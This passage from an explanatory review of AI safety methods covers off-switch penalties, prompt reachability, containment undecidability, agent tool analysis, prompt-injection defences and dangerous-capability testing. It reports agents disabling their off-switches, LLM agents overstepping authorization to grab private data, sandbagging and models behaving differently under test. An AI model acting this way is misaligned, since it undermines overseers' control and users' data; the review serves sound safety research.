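- New reward = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

The auxiliary rewards do not have to resemble what the designers want. In the box grid, five randomly generated ones were enough to prevent the side effect, probably because an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many. But with λ above 1, the agent never ended an episode by reaching its goal, because it could not collect any auxiliary reward after the episode ended.

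Under both methods, some agents disabled their off-switches. An agent that has been switched off can reach almost no other states, so disabling the switch preserves reachability. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents penalised only for losses disabled it when losses were measured against a baseline in which the agent had never acted. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well, but the simplest version of their method also failed, because the shutdown came two steps later. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on, and each later step counts for 0.996 of the one before. Disabling the switch at once is worth 250, and doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next. The penalty is the difference, which is only 1, whereas a comparison with actually being shut down would make it 250. Turner and colleagues suggested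 simulating several steps ahead, which requires a model of the environment.

These penalties are now mainly of historical interest. The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is feasible only in very small worlds. "Doing nothing" is also a poor baseline for an agent driving on a winding road, because the car would crash. And a penalty leaves the agent able to push the box into the corner, so in the terms used earlier it gives safety by intention. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a recent successor, replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the system runs, which guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This is more practical, but it does not make those outcomes unreachable.

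### Which outputs a prompt can produce

For a language model, the state is the text so far and the control is whatever the user adds to it. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi et al., 2023) defines the *reachable output set* of a given text as every output that some added prompt can make the model produce. The paper measures the size of this set for three open-weight models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b.

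They took short passages from Wikipedia, chose a target for the next *token* (a word or part of a word), and searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that would make the target the model's first choice. The results depended on how they chose the target:

| Target token | Share reached |
|---|---|
| The actual next token in the passage | at least 97% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | at least 85% |
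| Any token, from the most to the least likely (Falcon-7b) | 46% |

In some cases, adding four or fewer tokens to the input made one of the least likely output tokens the most likely. The low probability a model assigns to an output is therefore poor evidence that nobody can elicit it.

The 54 per cent that the search missed may still be reachable, because a prompt that wasn't tested might work. Falcon has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁸ ten-token prompts, far too many to test. Real prompts can be thousands of tokens long.

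Bhargava and colleagues also proved that some outputs are unreachable, but only for a single *self-attention* layer, the part of a language model in which tokens exchange information. The layer's output is the sum of a contribution from the fixed text and one from the prompt. To hit a target exactly, the prompt has to cancel whatever part of the text's contribution points in the wrong direction. Each prompt token can cancel at most some amount γ, so a prompt of k tokens cannot reach the target if

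- size of the part to cancel > kγ

If that part has size 0.5 and γ is 0.1, no prompt of four or fewer tokens can reach the target, but the theorem doesn't rule out a prompt of five. The theorem excludes fewer outputs as prompts get longer, and a full model has many layers with other operations between them. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a review of this field, likewise takes its lower bounds on the reachable set from successful prompts and its upper bounds from results about self-attention.

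Other results establish that there are outputs a model cannot produce, but do not identify them. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, for one class of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, no prompt of a given length can produce certain pairs of successive outputs. The outputs in this theorem are lists of numbers inside the network, whereas a safety analyst would need to know that a particular harmful text is unreachable.

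Even a complete list of reachable outputs would not measure danger very well. A user can get many models to print a working virus by pasting it in and asking for a copy, which gives the user nothing new. The search for magic words has a similar limitation because whoever runs it must know the target in advance. The risk of misuse depends on whether someone who lacks the answer can write a prompt that produces it.

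Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, replace the search with random sampling, which gives a statistical guarantee for any model without looking inside it. They sort outputs into N categories, choose a distribution of prompts, and ignore any category with a probability below p. To see all the others at least once with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to draw m samples, where

- m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

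With two categories, "safe" and "unsafe", a p of 1 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, this comes to 368 samples. If all 368 are safe, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one prompt in a hundred from that distribution gives an unsafe output. The paper calls a category "unreachable" with this confidence if it never appears in the samples, but the theorem supports that only for categories with a probability of at least p. A user who makes many attempts may still get a rarer unsafe output.

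The guarantee also applies only to the chosen distribution, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, and an attacker will choose different prompts. In their experiments, they asked three small language models for stories at a given level of formality, from 0 to 1, and told each model after every attempt how far off it was. With no examples in the prompt, none of the models could be steered to every level within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, from at least 90 per cent of the opening messages, but SmolLM3-3B still could not. Yet the researchers had checked beforehand that some input did reach the requested levels. They conclude that control over these models is fragile. This fragility makes it harder for a user to get a particular result, but it does not protect against someone who is free to look for a better prompt.

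### Whether containment is undecidable

Sampling and search can't prove that a harmful output is unreachable. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a 2016 preprint of a paper published in 2021, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether a harmful output is reachable by analysing the program itself. Like the proof about access rights by Harrison and colleagues, theirs relies on the fact that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish (the *halting problem*).

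1. Suppose an algorithm, Harm, could tell for every program and input whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then carries out a harmful act.
3. The new program does harm exactly when T finishes.
4. Harm would therefore reveal whether T finishes. Since no algorithm can do this for every T, Harm cannot exist.

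The result is also a case of Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to alignment.

The conclusion about containment depends on a strict definition. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". A strategy that never lets the machine act would be safe but would not meet this definition. The proof therefore rules out a perfect filter, one that blocks every harmful program and no harmless one. A cautious filter can still prevent the harm by rejecting every program that contains the harmful act, but it would reject the program in step 2 even if T runs forever and the act never happens.

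Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, reply that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, and that developers can choose which programs to build. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes, so if its input has L bits, a tester could in principle decide the question by checking all 2^L inputs. This is infeasible in practice, because a 100-character message at eight bits per character has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible values.

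They therefore suggest checking each output as it appears. A judge program approves the output or replaces it with a harmless default, so no rejected output gets out. The database server that rejects deletions works this way. The guarantee fails if the model runs in a loop with no fixed end, as agents often do, because the judge may never receive a final output to check. Stopping the loop after a set number of steps restores the guarantee. Somebody still has to write the judge, which is easy for a rule like "no deletions" but very hard for "no harm to people".

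Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, but say that a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted. They may be right, but the theorem does not prove this claim about usefulness. The claim returns to the earlier dilemma of whether any set of abilities would let a system do the job without also letting it cause the harm.

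### What a guarantee would need

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes the components that a proof of safety for an AI system would require. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a guarantee that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model may leave out details that don't matter to the specification, but where effects are uncertain, it should, if feasible, include more effects than can really happen.

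For the car with the automatic brake, the world model is the equation of motion with the limits on acceleration and braking, the specification is that the car never hits the wall, and the verifier is the calculation that gave 74.4 metres. On ice, the car would crash even though the proof would still be correct for the world model.

Specifications have turned out to be a bottleneck for verification. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies published since 2022, found that when researchers translate ordinary-language instructions into formal rules, the rules are usually well formed but often differ in meaning from the instructions. A verifier can then prove that an agent obeys a rule nobody intended.

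World models are at an earlier stage. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes verifiable ones as still "challenging to construct". It also lists a way to avoid modelling the AI itself, by having the AI write out what it has learned as ordinary code that a verifier can check. This would work only for some skills. For example, a physicist can write a program that steers a rocket, but not one that recognises faces the way the physicist does. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes, as a vision for future research, that agents learn verifiable world models as they go. It cites work in which researchers could measure the error in a learned model.

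The survey rates *runtime monitoring*, which checks an agent's actions as it works, as the most mature method for language model agents and the only one with demonstrated use in production. Its guarantees cover one step or a few, so a monitor can approve each step of a plan that ends badly. Monitoring also interferes with the agent's work. In one study of agents handling customer transactions, the agents did not reliably complete the task safely even when most of the individually unsafe actions were blocked.

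The survey found no approach that is at once sound (it never approves an unsafe plan), complete (it never rejects a safe one), scalable, faithful to what people meant, and useful. For arbitrary programs, the halting problem rules out having both soundness and completeness, so a designer who insists on soundness has to accept that some safe plans will be rejected.

Reachability analysis is most promising when the AI's surroundings are software, because engineers can observe and test software far more easily than they can model a society. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) models only the tools and data around the language model, which it treats as an opaque controller that a developer will replace within months. The study built one safety filter from the logs of a simple scripted agent, then tested it with that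 agent and with three open-weight language models. The filter stays valid when the model changes, as long as the logs accurately show what the tools do, but a more skilled model may use the tools in ways that the scripted agent never tried.

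## Program analysis of what an agent's tools can reach

A safety filter built from logs can only reflect what an agent's tools did in past runs. The tools' code is better evidence of what they could do in other runs. *Static analysis* examines a program's code without running it, and programmers have long used it to find out where data can go. One common form, *taint analysis*, marks data from a chosen source, such as a file of passwords, and checks whether it can reach a dangerous operation, such as sending a message over the internet.

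To follow data through a function, the analysis needs to know how the function's output depends on its inputs. It can work this out from the code of an ordinary function. But an AI agent sends text to a language model and acts on the reply, and the agent's code doesn't determine how the reply depends on the text. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* that this leaves two simple options. The analysis can assume that everything in the prompt can affect the reply, which causes many false alarms, or that nothing can, which hides real leaks. The paper reports that CodeQL and Semgrep, two established analysis tools, lose track of any data that passes through a model.

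The reply also determines what the agent does next. In ordinary software, the code fixes which component can call which, but an agent's model picks the next tool while the program is running and may pick a different one next time.

The model chooses tools by their written descriptions and never sees their code, so a description can be wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose a tool described as fetching the weather forecast also reads a file of credentials and sends it out with the request. Every ordinary use would then leak the credentials. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which 10 to 13 per cent of tool descriptions disagreed with the code. Many of these mismatches may be harmless, since a programmer can easily change a tool and forget to update its description, but they make descriptions a poor guide to what an agent can do. There are also too many tools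 to check by hand. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026.

### How ACaM works

Santra and colleagues' program, also called ACaM, works out each tool's capabilities from its code instead of its description. It can't predict which tools the model will choose, so it assumes the model may call any of its tools, in any order, and pass on anything it has read. Everything the agent could do under these assumptions is its potential authority, in Spiessens and Van Roy's sense.

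The paper's main example is an agent with two tools. The first, get_news, fetches headlines from a news service. It identifies itself with a secret token, which it also stores in a shared memory area next to the user's language setting. The second, sync_prefs, copies everything in that area to a server that keeps users' preferences. Each tool looks harmless on its own, but together they send the news token to a server that has no use for it. ACaM finds this in five stages:

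1. **Mapping the agent.** ACaM divides the code into components, such as tools and the main control loop, and lists the channels that carry data between them, such as files, shared memory and network connections. It labels each channel public, internal or secret. The token's source is secret because of its name, the shared memory starts as internal, and the network connections are public.
2. **Choosing the questions.** Every component gets the same 19 questions, such as whether it reads a secret or runs code that a model wrote. A language model adds questions for the particular agent. Here it adds whether a secret passes between the two tools through shared memory.
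3. **Following the data.** ACaM analyses the components that write to a channel before those that read from it. Since get_news writes the token to shared memory, the label on that memory rises to secret, and sync_prefs now counts as reading a secret that get_news wrote.
4. **Answering the questions.** Static analysis gives every answer that a component's own code settles. A language model gives the rest, and its answer can depend on what another component does.
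5. **Resolving the conditions.** ACaM goes through the conditional answers repeatedly until nothing changes, much as the closure algorithm does. Any answer that is still open becomes "unknown".

The last two stages give these answers for the example:

| Question | After stage 4 | After stage 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Does get_news read a secret? | Yes | Yes |
| Does get_news leak a secret itself? | No | No |
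| Does sync_prefs leak a secret? | Only if get_news writes one to shared memory | Yes |
| Does get_news pass on a secret that then leaks? | Only if sync_prefs leaks it | Yes |

Engineers can search the resulting graph for dangerous paths. They can look for paths from a secret to an outside connection, which in this example reveals the token's route through get_news, the shared memory and sync_prefs to the preferences server. They can also look for paths from untrusted text to a component that runs code. ACaM tracks secrets and untrusted text separately. Web pages count as public, so if ACaM used only a single scale of secrecy, it could no longer trace their text once it was mixed with more sensitive data.

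In ACaM, a language model may never override a fact that static analysis has established. In stage 1, the model may raise a channel's label but not lower it. In stage 4, it receives the settled answers as final, and ACaM recomputes them after every reply. Santra and colleagues divide the work this way because the two methods have different weaknesses. Static analysis can establish that a tool's behaviour depends on a variable, but not whether that variable controls the user's privileges or only the user's language. A language model can usually tell which, but it loses steps in long chains and tends to treat a tool's description as true.

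The rule still leaves important decisions to the language model. Static analysis can establish that the token reaches the preferences server, but get_news also properly sends the token to a server, to log in. Sending the token is a leak only if the server doesn't need it, and the language model decides whether it does. If the model wrongly decided that the preferences server needed the token, no fact from the code would correct the mistake.

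### How well it works

Santra and colleagues collected 43 agents from public code repositories, averaging about six tools each. They worked out the correct answers by hand for 24 agents, 10 real ones and 14 variants of these with planted leaks. They scored the answers to the 19 questions by macro-F1, which penalises both missed capabilities and false alarms and gives each possible answer equal weight. For the planted leaks, they also scored how well each method reconstructed the *threat chain*, the route from the secret to the outside world, by checking seven facts about each leak.

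| Method | Macro-F1, 24 agents | Threat chains, 14 variants |
|---|---|---|
| ACaM | 98.3% | 0.980 |
| ACaM without a language model | 93.4% | not tested |
| Best language model without static analysis | 81.4% | 0.903 |
| Best conventional static analysis | not tested | 0.342 |

Most of the accuracy on the 19 questions comes from reading the code. Adding the language model raises the score from 92.3 to 99.3 per cent on the variants and from 94.4 to 97.3 per cent on the real agents. Language models working alone usually identified the secret and the point where it left the agent, but they failed to give the full sequence of steps between the two 40 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for ACaM.

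These scores may be somewhat optimistic. Santra and colleagues planted the leaks themselves. They modelled them on publicly disclosed flaws, but a tool's designers are likely to think of the kinds of leak it was built to find. The 24 agents are also based on only ten programs.

Santra and colleagues ran ACaM on all 43 unmodified agents, and it reported 123 paths of the most serious kind, 107 that could let an outsider run code and 16 that exposed credentials. They confirmed by hand that each one exists in the code. About 1,800 other paths are less certain, because a language model confirmed them and people did not review them all. Most of these are paths by which untrusted text can reach the model, as it can in almost any agent that reads web pages or emails.

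A path in the code is not always exploitable. Santra and colleagues built working demonstrations for ten of the more serious findings and reported them to the maintainers. Some of these demonstrations worked before the model had made any decision, so safety training could not have prevented them. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in these 43 agents, so the number ACaM missed is unknown.

The analysis costs about $0.77 and takes about a minute per agent, so a company could repeat it whenever it changes a tool.

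### What a clean result leaves out

ACaM analyzes only Python source code. It cannot analyze the internals of remote services or compiled components, and it does not cover deliberately obfuscated code or code that changes itself after deployment. It marks anything it can't resolve as "unknown" instead of safe. This is the right default, because a cautious analyst can then treat every unknown as dangerous.

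But ACaM makes an exception for files whose names a program assembles while running, for example from a user's input. It labels these files internal, because labelling them all secret would hide the real findings among false alarms. ACaM could therefore report no problem with an agent that reads a password file in this way.

If an agent has a tool that runs arbitrary code, its reachable set includes everything that the account running the code is allowed to do. ACaM can report that the agent has such a tool, but the analyst has to go back to the account's permissions to determine what the agent can reach.

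ACaM can also raise false alarms, both because it makes a cautious assumption about what the model may pass on and because it does not account for code that cleans data before use.

### Following data through the model

Xu and colleagues try to reduce such false alarms by estimating which parts of a prompt affect the reply. They collected 8,119 examples from real programs, each pairing a value that the program inserts into a prompt with the model's reply. They sorted the examples into 25 categories by what the model did with the value, such as copying it word for word, summarising it, or reducing it to a yes or no. In four categories, the value counted as having no effect because the model ignored it, lacked the context to use it, lacked the necessary ability, or refused. Only 7 per cent of the values fell entirely into these four.

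The method was tested on 353 pairs, each made up of an inserted value and a dangerous operation elsewhere in the program. Human reviewers judged that an attacker who controlled the value could influence the operation in 110 of them. Predicting such influence for every pair gave an F1 score of 47.5 per cent, the best language model reading the code alone scored 62.8, and the new method scored 81.7.

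For safety, the kind of error matters more than the overall score. A method that assumes everything gets through misses none of the 110 dangerous pairs but raises 243 false alarms. The new method's reported precision and recall imply about 39 false alarms and 7 missed pairs, but the paper's discussion of errors gives 17 of each. Fewer false alarms would help a programmer with limited time to look for bugs, but someone trying to show that an agent cannot leak data would probably prefer the method that misses nothing.

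The categories also cannot explain most of the improvement. Only 30 of the 353 pairs involved a value the model ignored, and the other three categories without effect were even rarer. Most of the false alarms must therefore have disappeared in a second step, in which a language model reads the code to check whether the reply can reach the dangerous operation.

A more basic problem is that the categories describe what a model did with one plausible value. A model that ignores a customer's name may not ignore a name that contains an instruction. Counting refusals as "no effect" also makes the result depend on the model's propensity to refuse, which a different prompt or a new version of the model can change. Xu and colleagues partly acknowledge this by claiming only that the method is reliable if the categories are right. They leave chains of several model calls, which most agents use, to future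 work.

### Least autonomy

ACaM analyses one system's code at a time. A large company may have dozens of agents that affect each other by writing to the same files or sending messages. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that least privilege is not enough here, because an agent with few permissions may influence another with many. It proposes *least autonomy*, which limits what an agent can reach through the agents it influences.

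The model starts from a tree of the company's departments and resources. The *blast radius* of two actions measures how far apart their resources are in the tree:

- blast radius = sensitivity × 2^−(2D + 1)

Here D is the depth in the tree of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and sensitivity is a number from 1 to 2. For two actions with a sensitivity of 1.75, one in Finance and one in Engineering, the blast radius is about 0.22 if both departments belong to Operations, at depth 1. If only the company as a whole contains both resources, D is 0 and the blast radius is about 0.88.

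One agent counts as influencing another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages, provided that the blast radius between their actions reaches a threshold. Messages count in both directions, because a reply can also carry instructions. A system then satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- No agent's actions, together with those of every agent it can influence directly or through others, span more than a fixed blast radius.
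- Someone has explicitly approved every influence of one agent on another.
- No agent can influence the one that approves its requests, no approver can influence the agent whose access it approves, and no chain of influence joins departments that the company wants to keep separate.

In Parisel's worked example, one agent requests a release and writes the supporting evidence, and another reads the evidence and decides whether to approve the release. Neither has excessive reach, so a review of their permissions would probably pass both. The model flags the pair because the requester can influence the decision.

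That warning depends on the threshold, which the company chooses. In the example, the influence only just reaches the threshold, so raising it slightly would remove the warning without making the arrangement safer. The blast radius also does not reflect what an action does. Reading a database and deleting it each have a blast radius of zero because both involve the same resource.

People supply the tree, the sensitivities and the list of approved influences for Parisel's model, whereas ACaM extracts its facts from code. A company could use ACaM to find which agents write to a shared file, and then use Parisel's conditions to decide whether they should. Parisel's example is invented, and he has not tested the model on a real company, so it is unclear how many warnings it would give or how many would matter.

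### Enforcing limits at run time

Analysis before deployment can find a dangerous path but cannot block it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, which blocks such paths while the agent works. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that calls the necessary tools. A second model, which cannot call any tools, extracts information from untrusted text such as emails. A separate interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks a security policy before every tool call.

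Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in yesterday's meeting notes. A hidden instruction in the notes cannot add a step to the program, because the first model never reads the notes. It could still change the address, but the interpreter tracks that the address came from the notes, and the policy can block the report from going to anyone not already allowed to read it. This design avoids the problem that everything a model writes after reading an untrusted email may depend on that email.

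CaMeL's protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a collection of realistic agent tasks, an agent using CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. Giving up seven percentage points seems reasonable for an agent with access to bank accounts, but perhaps not for one that only reads public websites. The guarantee also covers only what the policy forbids, so a misleading email can still produce a misleading summary.

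Someone also has to write the policy. Santra and colleagues suggest generating it from ACaM's graph, which already records what each tool needs, but they have not built this. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. The two main unsolved problems they name are enforcement at run time and limiting what many individually permitted actions can add up to.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, report a smaller loss of usefulness. Their system labels every agent, tool and database, and applies rules about which may follow which. No attack in their benchmarks succeeded, and the protected agent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected one. But they assume all tools are trustworthy, which the mismatches between tools' descriptions and their code cast doubt on. They also assume an agent oversteps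 its authority only when an attacker prompts it to, and tests without any attacker cast doubt on that.

### Agents that overstep without an attacker

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that go beyond their authorisation because doing so seems useful. In one example, a user asks an agent to draft a follow-up email and supplies the contact's details. The agent could write the email from these details, but it also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox for more material.

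They built 648 tasks of this kind, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut that was not permitted. Details in the tools' results made the shortcut seem like the natural next step, but no instruction told the model to take it. They tested 13 language models. The most capable models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several Qwen models, overstepped in 43 to 61 per cent of runs. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest rate, 3 per cent, but it completed only 27 per cent of the tasks, so it may have stayed within its limits mainly by doing little.

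The shortcuts were usually unnecessary. For 86 per cent of the tasks analysed, at least one run by any model finished the task without overstepping. The most common violation was collecting more data than the task needed, usually in the first half of a run.

Making an agent plan first and then carry out the plan did not solve the problem. With one Qwen model, overstepping fell from 61 to 8 per cent of runs, but the share of within-bounds runs that completed the task also fell, from 94 to 23 per cent.

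These rates do not show how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because every task included a temptation. Some tasks may also have been unfair, since a person who checked 20 of them found the permitted route workable in only 70 per cent. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better or worse.

The shortcuts worked because the agents already had the tools. An analysis of the email agent's code would have listed the manager's mailbox as reachable before any model ran, whatever the user asked for. Cao and colleagues' results are a reason to expect capable agents to use such access when it looks helpful, so a company that only wants the agent to draft an email should not connect it to the manager's mailbox.

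## Tests that a model cannot do something dangerous

A company can keep its own agent out of a manager's mailbox, but the developer of a public model can't choose what users connect the model to. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's network may already have a computer, an internet connection and plenty of time, and lack only the skill. To argue that the model is safe in this person's hands, the developer can try to show that the model lacks the skill too.

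Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out what such an inability argument has to establish. A *safety case* is a document that gives a developer's reasons and evidence for thinking that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular use. Companies in nuclear power and aviation already write them. The inability version assumes no safeguards at all, so the model has to be unable to cause the harm even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out a version for cyberattacks, partly to make explicit an argument that developers were already relying on without spelling it out. It has five steps:

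1. A team of experts lists the ways in which users, or the model itself, could cause the harm if nothing restricted them.
2. For each of these, the team chooses *proxy tasks*, which are safe to test and which any model able to cause the harm could do.
3. Testers use the best prompts, tools and further training they can find to get the model to do the proxy tasks.
4. The model fails anyway.
5. It fails by a wide enough margin that it will probably keep failing as people find better ways to use it.

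### How each step can go wrong

Goemans and colleagues describe each threat by its attacker, method and target. One of their examples is a model that helps someone with no technical expertise find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. No team can test every combination, so they suggest testing at least the easiest attacks, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumes that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for models. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard. A model might therefore fail at the easy attacks and still help with a harder one.

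The list of threats will also be incomplete. Governments keep some attack methods secret, and nobody can list kinds of attack that don't exist yet. Goemans and colleagues propose that developers watch for new kinds of attack after release and take the model offline if a serious one appears. They acknowledge that the harm could happen before the developer responds, and that developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. Developers also can't withdraw a model once they have published its weights.

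Proxy tasks are necessary because it would be dangerous to test a model by letting it try to build a biological weapon. Clymer and colleagues suggest checking instead whether the model can answer more than half of a set of questions about how such weapons are developed. For a model that might spread across the internet and earn money for itself, they suggest checking whether it can set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs. Failing a proxy task shows that a model can't cause the harm only if every route to the harm requires the skill being tested. A model that can't open a Mechanical Turk account might still make money through fraud.

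The cyber template uses *capture-the-flag* challenges, puzzles in which the player finds a hidden piece of text by exploiting a weakness in a computer system. One set tests whether the model can discover flaws and another whether it can exploit them. Goemans and colleagues warn that separate scores may not reflect what a model can do when it combines both skills, which is another case of a conjunctive dependency. They would set the pass mark by measuring how well people at each level of expertise do without the model, but volunteers in an experiment may not try as hard as real criminals. A developer who wants to release a model also has an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly.

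A model's failure at the tasks means little if the testers didn't try hard enough to bring out its best performance. Clymer and colleagues consider *supervised fine-tuning* the best check. The testers record themselves doing the tasks and train the model on the recordings. If the model still fails, it probably can't do the tasks, at least by the methods shown in the recordings. This also helps against *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately performs badly, because the training pushes the model to copy successful work. Failure after trial-and-error training is weaker evidence, because that training reinforces successes and has nothing to reinforce if the model never succeeds.

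Fine-tuning can miss an ability too. The testers may have too few examples. A national intelligence agency, for instance, might have a private collection of software flaws that would make much better training material than theirs. The training may also not work properly, or the model may be able to succeed only by a method that the testers didn't think of. Clymer and colleagues add that a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training. They say researchers do not yet have a good understanding of when fine-tuning reliably reveals an ability.

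The developer needs the margin because the system can change after it is tested. The model may learn from its users, or a programmer may build better *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in stages. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketch a safety case that allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and scaffolding, plus additional training that uses a tenth of the original computation. Once progress exceeds this allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

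Testers can measure the margin by giving the model easier versions of the dangerous task. If it fails even the easy ones, it is probably far from being able to do the hard one. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe however cleverly anyone uses it. A model that fails only the hardest version has almost no margin, even though it also scores zero on that version.

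### What repeated failure proves

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and attempts are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 100 failures in 100 attempts, the bound is about 3 per cent. That sounds reassuring, but a user who makes 50 attempts at that rate has a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In general, if testers see n failures and a user then makes m attempts, the chance of at least one success could be as high as

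- 1 − 0.05^(m/n)

The bound depends only on the ratio of attempts to tests. If users make as many attempts as the testers did, the bound is 95 per cent, which guarantees almost nothing. To get it below 1 per cent for a user who makes 50 attempts, the testers would need about 15,000 failures in a row.

The 78 per cent is the worst case that fits the evidence reasonably well, and the real chance may be much lower. For example, someone who thought before the tests that every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely would, after seeing the 100 failures, put the chance of at least one success in the next 50 attempts at about 33 per cent. The figure would be lower still if there were good reasons, separate from the 100 failures, to think the task was far beyond the model.

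This matters most for very unlikely catastrophes. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues count a risk as unacceptable if it has at least a one in ten million chance per year of killing 1,000 people or more. Even if there were only one attempt a year, and every success killed that many, testers would need about 30 million failed attempts to support a claim, by repetition alone, that the risk was below this limit. Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical risk limits because they think that linking test scores to a precise probability of disaster would suggest more rigour than anyone can currently achieve.

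The calculation also assumes that the user's attempts resemble the tests. Running the same prompt 100 times provides evidence about that prompt, not a better one. Real attempts are often not independent either, because an attacker can learn from each failure, but a failed break-in may also set off an alarm that ends the attack.

It also matters whether the user can recognise a success. A stolen password either works or doesn't, so a hacker can try hundreds of suggestions and keep the one that works. Someone who gets 50 recipes for a toxin would have to test them in a laboratory, which takes time, materials and skill. Rare successes are therefore generally more worrying in hacking than in biology.

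### The elicitation gap

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the performance testers get from a model and the best anyone could get. It can widen after release even if the model doesn't change. Clymer and colleagues mention that chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, substantially increased what language models could do.

More recent tests show that a model can fail because it is stopped too early. AISI's standard cyber tests stop a model after 2.5 million tokens, so that results for different models are comparable. Under this limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six tasks that AISI estimates would take a human expert more than eight hours, and did so on every attempt. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. AISI reports that newer models benefit disproportionately from a higher limit, and that the limit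 and its simple scaffolding lead it to underestimate what models can do. A failure under the limit is poor evidence that a model cannot do a task, because an attacker can pay for more tokens.

Models may also perform differently when they recognise that they are in a test.

A test result applies only to the version of the model that the testers used, so a developer that tests an early version and releases a later one under the same name has not tested the model it released. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes a dispute about whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than GPT-5.5 or no better. People disagreed partly because there were two versions, an early one that performed about as well as GPT-5.5 and a much stronger one from April 2026.

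### Attacks on simulated networks

Capture-the-flag challenges test one skill at a time, but a real attack requires combining many. AISI therefore builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to take over step by step. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small company and requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

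AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 on average and never finished. A developer counting only finished attacks could have argued that Opus 4.6 lacked the capability, even though it was already getting halfway through the attack on average.

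AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and built a harder range called Zero Energy. The table gives the main results, with exact 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from the counts:

| Model | Range | Finished | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
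| Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

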